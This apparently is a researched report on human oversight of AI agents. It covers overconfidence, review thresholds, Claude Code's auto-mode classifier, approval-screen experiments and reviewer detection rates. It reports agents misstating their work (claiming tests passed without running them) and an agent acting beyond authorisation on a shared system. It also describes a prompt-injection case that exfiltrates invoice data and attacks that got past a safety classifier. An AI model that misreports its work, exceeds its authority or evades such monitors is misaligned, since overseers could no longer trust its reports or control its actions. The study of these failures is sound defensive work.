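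Agents are often far more overconfident than this. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026) gave 100 programming tasks to three models from late 2025 and asked each model to judge whether its solutions were correct. Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77% of the time on average and succeeded 22% of the time. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%.

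The models also ranked solutions poorly. Given one correct and one failed solution, GPT-5.2-Codex would rate the correct one higher about 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%. Guessing would give 50%. Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence. It also seemed to help Claude and Gemini tell correct solutions from failed ones, though with 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for correct and failed solutions by about the same amount.

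A firm can recalibrate an agent's stated confidence by replacing each level with the rate at which the agent was right in past cases at that level. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard method of this kind reduced the average gap between estimates and outcomes from 42 percentage points to 1. However, recalibration does not change how cases rank, so it cannot fix confidence estimates that barely separate good work from bad. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence was more useful because it helped to rank cases, but it still needed recalibration before anyone could read it as a probability.

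Training can also help an agent predict its failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The models learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

Recalibration may stop working when the agent or its cases change. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), tools such as web search make agents overconfident, so a firm that gives its agent a search tool should measure its calibration again. Different groups of cases can also need different thresholds. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), a model sorted news articles in several African languages. To reach 90% reliability, it had to defer 42.9% of the Somali articles but under 5% of those in Amharic, Yoruba and chiShona. A single threshold for all languages deferred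 only 9.5% of the Somali articles. The manufacturer could have the same problem with foreign suppliers' invoices, and the problem would not show up in an average over all invoices.

A threshold in code seems safer than telling the model to ask when unsure, because the firm can set it from its own costs and it stays the same when the model changes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or hand it to a person. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to do either at about 53% accuracy, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, reached that point at 91%. When they told the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as asking, which makes 75% the correct threshold, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 76% of the time, or 87% with more reasoning.

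### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

Two agents that make the same number of errors can need different amounts of human work if one is better at signalling doubtful cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this with READY, a method developed at Scale AI for deciding how much review an agent needs. They used 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent also states its confidence, and if that is below a threshold, the answer goes to a clinician.

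The reliability of the whole arrangement is

share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewer's success rate

Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to choose the threshold that met the target with the least review. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half, requiring 95% confidence that reliability was at least 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
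|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Share sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The two systems were 0.3 points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review to meet the same target. The formula implies that about 84% of Claude's unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

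No clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, whichever cases it received. Both systems would still meet the target with a less accurate reviewer, as long as that reviewer was right at least 80.5% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Claude. The 90% figure may be optimistic, since the deferred cases are probably harder than average and, if Turan's model is roughly right, a reviewer given more of them would do worse.

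The share of cases a person must review to meet a single target is also a rough measure, because agents tend to state confidence in round numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors, yet Qwen needed 61.9% of cases reviewed and MiniMax 33.9%. Qwen's nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points. A firm comparing agents should therefore look at several targets, including the one it needs, since an accounts department, for example, would be unlikely to accept a target of 76%.

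### When to ask during a long task

A confidence threshold sorts finished answers into those a person should review and those that can go through unreviewed. A long task also requires deciding when to stop and ask, because an early mistake can spoil the work that follows. For example, an agent reconciling a year of supplier statements might misread a tax column in January and repeat the mistake in every later month.

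Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise existing agents. They usually went through the same cycle:

1. **Confirm.** The user looks at the current result and decides whether it is right.
2. **Diagnose.** If it is wrong, the user goes through the steps in order to find the first error.
3. **Correct.** The user tells the agent what to change.
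4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Users have to confirm far too often if they check every step, but checking only at the end leaves them a long history to search and more work to repeat. Zhou and colleagues use a model to choose the checks that minimise the expected time to finish the whole task correctly, including the time spent waiting for the agent to redo work.

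Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end is the sum of three parts:

- the time to confirm step *j*
- the chance that all the steps up to *j* are right, times the expected time to finish from *j*
- for each step *m* where the first error could be, the chance of that error times the time it would cost, which is the time to diagnose the steps up to *m*, correct *m*, redo the steps from *m* to *j*, and finish from the last correct step

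The program starts from the check that always follows the final step and works backwards, finding the best next check for each possible starting point. The chance of at least one error rises quickly with the number of steps. If each step is right 90% of the time, ten steps in a row are all right only 35% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them.

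Nearly all the time saved came from runs with early errors. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error was early and 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was late. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the first error in a failed run typically occurs less than a fifth of the way through. But six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the checks would probably save less time with a more reliable agent. The experiment compared the schedule only with checking at the end, not with a simpler plan such as one check halfway.

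The model accounts only for time. In the shopping task, redoing a step took 20 seconds, whereas a wrong payment might be impossible to undo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later versions include money and risk, with mandatory checks before high-stakes actions. For now, the manufacturer could use such a schedule for the reconciliation and the cost rule for the payments that follow.

### Automated first review

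An automated reviewer can examine actions before any person does. In Claude Code's "auto mode," a second model, called a classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, and the user can review them later through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including commands to the computer, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

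The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker might have planted instructions in a web page or file. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company has since given the classifier some context, such as whether a code repository is public.

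The original design had more than 20 rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security (by turning off logging, for instance), trust unknown code or services, skip reviews, or interfere with other people's work. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer system, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is designed to block this, since the job might have belonged to someone else.

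The classifier has a quick first stage that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, followed by a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

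Even if the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of safe actions, most of its blocks can be mistaken. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then among 100,000 actions it would correctly block about 83 and wrongly block about 400. Sending every blocked action to a person would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove. The agent instead receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way, so after a mistaken block it usually just has to try again. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without an interface for asking a person, it stops.

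This design checks whether the user authorised an action, not whether the action is accurate. A classifier built this way for invoices might flag a payment that nobody had requested. It could not detect that a $4,800 payment should be $4,300, because the invoice and the order would both be tool results, which it does not see. Ordinary software can compare the two amounts before the payment reaches a reviewer.

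In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many subscribers, after an experiment in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. Some users set similar limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or messages to other people.

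Plans may also be worth reviewing. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference may be that users approve permission requests out of habit. Another part may be that plans need changing more often, since there are many reasonable ways to do a task and the user may prefer a different one.

### Letting the agent run

With auto mode, the user supervises mainly by watching and interrupting. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which covers the months before auto mode became the default, found that experienced users of Claude Code both approved more actions automatically and interrupted more often. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Claude also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and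 less often to ask for approval (11%).

The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This drop could mean either that the work improved or that staff paid less attention. The success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which suggests that the work improved, although Claude judged success.

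Under the cost rule, watching counts as little work per action, because one person can follow many actions without deciding on each. But the detection rate may be low, because people have to be looking at the right screen at the right moment.

People often won't be available to interrupt an agent while it works. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He started one agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. Nobody could have interrupted it at 3 a.m., but he could still read the changes in the morning before the company used them. If the agent had been making payments, they would already have gone out by then.

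## What the reviewer is shown

The clerk's decision to approve or refuse a tool call depends partly on what the screen shows. The shortest approval request shows only the next action, but the reason to refuse it may lie in an earlier step.

### When the next action looks harmless

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing instructions planted by an attacker, and it copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to email that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, but approving it would send the auditor the data the user wanted withheld.

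Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example and call it a cumulative authorization failure. A reviewer can see a local violation, such as an email to a barred recipient, in the tool call itself, but can see a cumulative one only by connecting the call to earlier steps. The manufacturer's $4,800 payment has the same problem, because the call does not include the $4,300 order.

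Computer commands can be even harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 31 of them an uninformative approval request was among the causes. In one case, a user asked an agent to replace one word in a file. The approval request showed a dense line of code and included an option not to be asked about that editing command again. Short commands can be just as hard to judge, since a person who approves `python3 setup.py` also approves whatever code is in that file.

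### Too much to read

The obvious remedy is to show the reviewer the trace, the record of the agent's steps, but traces are long. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 coding sessions and found that the agent took a median of 59 actions per session.

Most steps also have little to do with whether the result is right. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) marked the steps someone would need to check the answer in 96 runs by web-browsing agents. The average run had 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 were marked. The rest were steps such as loading pages, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

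An agent's own summary is much shorter than the trace, but it is a poor substitute for it. In the coding sessions, the median final message contained four claims, and on average these messages covered about one action in eleven. Unsupported claims are a bigger problem than omissions. About a third of the claims were about outcomes, and the log did not always contain an action that could have produced the reported outcome. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had created a request to merge its code, when it had only looked at existing material.

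Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. This matters if a person approved the plan, because a clerk who told the agent to hold every invoice more than 2% above its order could read a message that closely matches that instruction even though the agent did something else. All the sessions were programming work, and 83% used Claude Code, so agents in accounts departments may behave differently.

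### Three studies of Magentic-UI

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, looked for something between a full trace and a short summary. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that lets users edit its plan. The participants in each study were 12 employees of a large technology firm.

Magentic-UI shows the reviewer the plan, a description of each action, and a summary of any group of actions the reviewer collapses. A second panel shows the browser live while the agent works and keeps a series of screenshots, which the reviewer can open from the matching action. The system asks for approval before irreversible actions, and at the end it presents its answer with a summary of how it got there.

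In the first study, participants used these features while running three tasks at once. The participant and the agent got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of 10 searches for tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the cart held two items, but the log listed three and the participant believed it. Nine of the 12 participants found the material wordy, repetitive or hard to follow.

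The second study tested three kinds of summary and kept the full trace available. Participants saw a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct.

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | A short text, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
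| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The comparison is rough because each summary came with only three tasks, which differed between summaries. For some tasks, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response. Participants' explanations are more informative. Several accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes this mistake easy. An agent that reads an invoice, finds the order and checks the mailbox has followed a sensible process, even if it misread the amount.

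The specification instead focuses on what must be true of the answer. Its list of assumptions covers choices the user never made, such as that a family buying museum passes will not bring guests. Participants liked this summary best on average, though some found it hard to connect to what the agent had done. Eight of them ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, and the full trace came first.

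For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

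| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time when the participant found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' *g* measures the size of a difference relative to how much individual results vary:

*g* = *J* × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

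The standard deviation measures that variation, and *J*, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. Participants who found an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds and *J* about 0.97, which gives a *g* of −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, whatever the sign. These labels don't indicate practical importance, since the same 41 seconds would give a larger *g* if participants' times had varied less.

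The new interface apparently did not change the detection rate. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two right answers with the standard trace and none with the new interface.

Confidence rose most when participants had missed an error. This is worrying because a clerk who feels sure about a payment has less reason to look at it again. The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's trace, so participants saw a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

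These are small samples. The 95% interval for the time saved extends slightly past zero, and the interval for confidence after a missed error runs from 0.01 to 1.88. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages that an agent relied on, highlights the relevant parts and lets the reviewer use the pages directly. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. Those who reached the correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with a display of source links. Accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% with the links, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence was clearly higher with HANSEL, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82.

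*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that its 36 participants were often very confident while missing silent defects in an agent's code.

### Four approval screens

The Magentic-UI and HANSEL experiments concern finished work. Hossain and colleagues tested the approval request itself, with 80 volunteers who each made 12 decisions, 960 in all. Half the requests were legitimate and half broke the user's instructions, either in the action itself or through earlier steps. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four screens:

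1. A short description of the action.
2. The description and the exact arguments of the tool call.
3. The same, with the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier event in time order.
4. The same facts as the third screen, but with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated in one place.

In the auditor example, the fourth screen shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. It does not label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with "summary totals only".

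| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| 2. Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| 3. Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| 4. Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third. The 95% interval for that fall is roughly 10 to 35 points if every decision is treated as independent. Each person judged six unsafe requests, so the true interval is probably wider, but some benefit is likely.

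Organising the same information better may also have helped. Unsafe approvals fell by another 8.3 points between the third screen and the fourth. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task and the length of the workflow, Hossain and colleagues estimated a fall of 7.9 points. The 95% interval is from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. People were somewhat faster with the fourth screen than with the third and understood the requests slightly better, though the gain in understanding is also uncertain.

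The organised screen did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with each display, the log and the organised screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for these cases, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

Fuller screens may also lead people to reject more legitimate requests. The false rejection rate rose from 8.3% on the first screen to 14.2% on the fourth. At these rates, if 20 of 1,000 payments were wrong, a clerk with the first screen would catch nine of them and block about 82 correct payments. A clerk with the fourth would catch about 15 and block about 139. At $500 per wrong payment and $20 per false rejection, the extra catches save about $3,100 and the extra blocks cost about $1,100, before counting the clerk's time. The extra blocks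 would cost more than the extra catches save if a wrong payment cost less than about $185.

That calculation assumes the rates would be the same in real work, which is doubtful. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and half of what they saw was unsafe. A clerk who sees only one wrong payment in 50 may get used to approving payments.

### Working out the combined effect

The participants saw statements of the combined effect that were correct. In real use, software has to produce them, and a reviewer may trust a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the tool calls and their effects directly, without relying on the agent's description of them. It also tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file from two others, then

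ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(file 1) ∪ ancestry(file 2)

The new file keeps at least all the ancestors of both. The record for report.csv therefore still includes the raw invoice rows, even if the agent has renamed or copied the file several times. This rule is deliberately cautious, because even a file of totals descends from the raw rows. The monitor has to check how the agent made the file before comparing it with the user's instructions and classing the action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

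The monitor flagged 107 of 120 scripted actions that broke the instructions, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also wrongly flagged five of 120 legitimate actions. Its detection of cumulative violations depended heavily on its record of earlier steps. It flagged 86% of them with the full record, 60% without the ancestry links and 20% without any memory of earlier steps. When part of the event record was missing, it flagged 64%.

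The same monitor can block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, this cut the runs in which an unauthorised action went through from 52 of 120 to six, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking clear violations automatically and sending the "unknown" cases to a person with a note of what is missing, but they did not test this with reviewers.

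Software could also help choose which earlier decisions to show a reviewer. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested models as monitors of coding work. Some decisions were easy to overlook, such as a change from counting only exact matches to accepting answers with a similar meaning, which alters what a test score means. In most settings, grouping related evidence and linking it to the source helped the eight models find such decisions and the evidence for them. This is promising for automated reviewers, but the main tests did not measure whether grouped evidence helps people make better decisions.

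### A screen for one payment

The evidence suggests five design rules for an approval screen: restate the user's limits, show the exact action from a trusted record, state the combined consequence, link the evidence, and show gaps as gaps. The manufacturer could apply them to the $4,800 invoice like this:

```
PAYMENT WAITING FOR YOUR DECISION

Your instruction   "Pay an invoice above its order only if
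                   the buyer has agreed to the difference."

Exact action       Pay $4,800.00 to supplier 88
                   Invoice 2041, account ending 7731
                   (from the stored tool call)

Consequence        This payment is $500.00 above the order.
                   The only explanation found is an email
                   from the supplier.

Evidence           [Open] Order 118: $4,300.00
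                   [Open] Invoice 2041: $4,800.00
                   [Open] Supplier's email: "$500 surcharge"

Not found          Any message in which the buyer agrees.
                   Searched: shared mailbox
                   Not searched: contracts folder

[Approve]   [Change amount]   [Reject and give reason]
```

A conventional request might read "Pay supplier 88 for invoice 2041?" and leave the clerk to remember the instruction and find the order.

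**The instruction** appears in the user's own words, so the clerk doesn't have to rely on memory or on the agent's paraphrase. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) makes a related proposal to arrange the record of a run around what the user delegated instead of listing events in time order. The four-screen experiment supports this rule only indirectly, because the third screen added the instructions and the log together, and either could account for the 10.8-point fall in unsafe approvals.

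**The exact action** comes from the stored tool call. Unsafe approvals fell by 11.7 points when people saw the exact arguments, though a rough interval for that step alone includes zero. The support for using a trusted record comes from examples such as the pizza order and the tests that never ran. None of these experiments compared a screen built from the record with one written by the agent.

For computer commands, even an accurate record of the call may not be enough, because the command's text doesn't reveal what it will do. Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent run the command while the file system holds back the changes. The user then reviews which files the agent has added, altered or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. This works for changes to files, but reading a secret can't be undone, so the system still has to ask before the agent reads one.

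**The consequence** brings together the order, the invoice and the email, which the agent read at different points in the run. Like the fourth screen in the experiment, it describes the effect and leaves the decision to the clerk. This rule is sensible, but its experimental support is weak. The best estimate favours it, but the interval for the organised screen as a whole includes zero, and that screen also linked the evidence, so any benefit may not come from this rule alone.

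**The links** let the clerk open the order and the email without searching for them. The Magentic-UI and HANSEL experiments suggest that such links save time. Neither showed a clear improvement in accuracy, and both found higher confidence, so a manufacturer that adds links should not assume that its clerks will catch more errors. It may also need to make clerks think before they see the agent's conclusion.

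**The gaps** are the most useful part of this screen, because the buyer's missing agreement should stop the payment. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies valued seeing what the agent had assumed or failed to find. HANSEL can also make some gaps obvious. In one run, the agent answered from its own knowledge when asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum, so there was no supporting page to display. None of these experiments isolated the effect of showing gaps on the detection rate, so the proposal to show them still rests on reasoning.

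The list of gaps can be incomplete. If the software overlooks the missing agreement, the screen will look reassuring, as a wrong green tick does. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment that measures how often reviewers notice deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. The manufacturer could run a small version of this test before relying on the screen, for example by leaving the order out of some test requests and counting how many the clerk still approves.

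## How often reviewers catch errors

In the experiment with four approval screens, half the requests were unsafe, a far larger share than a clerk or programmer would see at work. Reviewers could catch a much smaller share of the unsafe ones when nearly all requests are harmless.

### One dangerous command per session

In 2026, before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they answered permission requests as they worked in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

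People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The 95% intervals are roughly 12% to 16% for people and 87% to 91% for auto mode, so chance explains little of the gap.

Two reviewers can still be better than one if they miss different things. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

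| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | **143** | **910** | **1,053** |

If either reviewer could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. People caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if the two sets of misses had been unrelated, so these commands seem to have been harder for people too.

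This affects what a second review is worth. Suppose an automated check as good as auto mode screened the manufacturer's payments, of which 2% are wrong, and a clerk as attentive as these testers then reviewed them at $1 each. The clerk would stop roughly one more wrong payment for every 9,000 payments reviewed. The clerk's review would pay for itself only if a wrong payment cost the firm at least about $9,000, instead of the $500 assumed earlier.

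People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of this decline may arise because testers who approve without reading work faster and are therefore more likely to reach 50 requests. Even the early rate is below the lowest detection rate in Turan's model of a tiring reviewer.

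At the manufacturer's costs, a $1 review would prevent $1.70 of loss if the clerk caught 17% of wrong payments, but only $0.50 if the clerk caught 5%. The same clerk's reviews could therefore be worth paying for in the morning but not by the end of a long queue.

The experiment may understate how well people can catch dangerous commands. The testers were working in somebody else's code and would have lost nothing if the database had been deleted. A programmer who could lose a month of her own work might read more carefully. On the other hand, the danger was plain from the text of the command. The auditor's spreadsheet in the earlier example looked harmless, and people would presumably catch fewer cases like that. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the results can't show whether a tester who caught one would have watched more closely for the next.

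The figures also cover only dangerous commands, so we can't tell from them how many harmless ones either reviewer would have blocked. Outside the experiment, Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission requests. If the testers' overall refusal rate was similar, then after 50 requests they were refusing dangerous commands barely more often than other commands.

Auto mode's 89% also depends on the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the code and data it was protecting.

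### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its August figure was 97%. Reviewers with approval rates this high could have almost any detection rate, as the example of the two clerks with identical approval rates showed, and most of the requests were surely safe. Users reject 39% of plans, but this is not a detection rate either, because some of those plans were probably acceptable.

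Many users no longer see permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

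A detection rate measured only on the requests people see therefore overstates how much protection human review provides. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions and people saw no requests in a quarter of them, catching 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw would mean blocking only about 10% of all dangerous commands.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database. Harmful actions of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those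 in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the gap could come from which sessions the software flagged. Suppose each mode had 24 seriously harmful sessions, all flagged. If the software flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions in total and 381 manual ones, the harmful shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%. This could happen if, for instance, the software tended to flag sessions in which auto mode had blocked something and no harm followed.

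Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer to approve each command by hand, and those sessions would contain more serious accidents even if manual approval worked well. The production data are consistent with the experiment, but they can't show on their own that auto mode prevented the harm.

### Defects that pass the tests

People who review finished work have more time and material than people who answer permission requests. *Looks Fine to Me* tested this kind of review with 36 people who had at least basic Python skills. Each completed six short programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a silent defect that passed the tests but broke a requirement. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

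Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They recognised four more but failed to repair them. A reviewer at an approval gate only has to refuse the work, so the relevant detection rate there would be 32 of 71, or 45%.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.50 on the task with the highest success rate (75%) and 4.08 on the task with the lowest (8%).

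People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. Comparing ratings between people did not help, because they used the scale differently.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Careful checking and repairing defects both take time, so the difference doesn't show that reviewers would catch more if they were told to spend five more minutes.

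Most people who missed a defect had checked something. The 43 failures divide as follows:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

A log that recorded only whether the reviewer had done some checking would have counted 37 of these 43 failures as reviewed.

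A visible failure may make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task whose tests had failed, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, and *Looks Fine to Me* treats the result as suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers in the accounts department may be likely to miss a wrong payment that follows 50 correct ones.

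People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first-round results. The share who made some extra check stayed at about 92%, so the improvement came from choosing better checks and interpreting them correctly. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

### Doctors given wrong advice

The best controlled evidence on expert reviewers comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The advice was optional,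 and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20. These scores average all six cases, but the faulty advice was wrong in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them.

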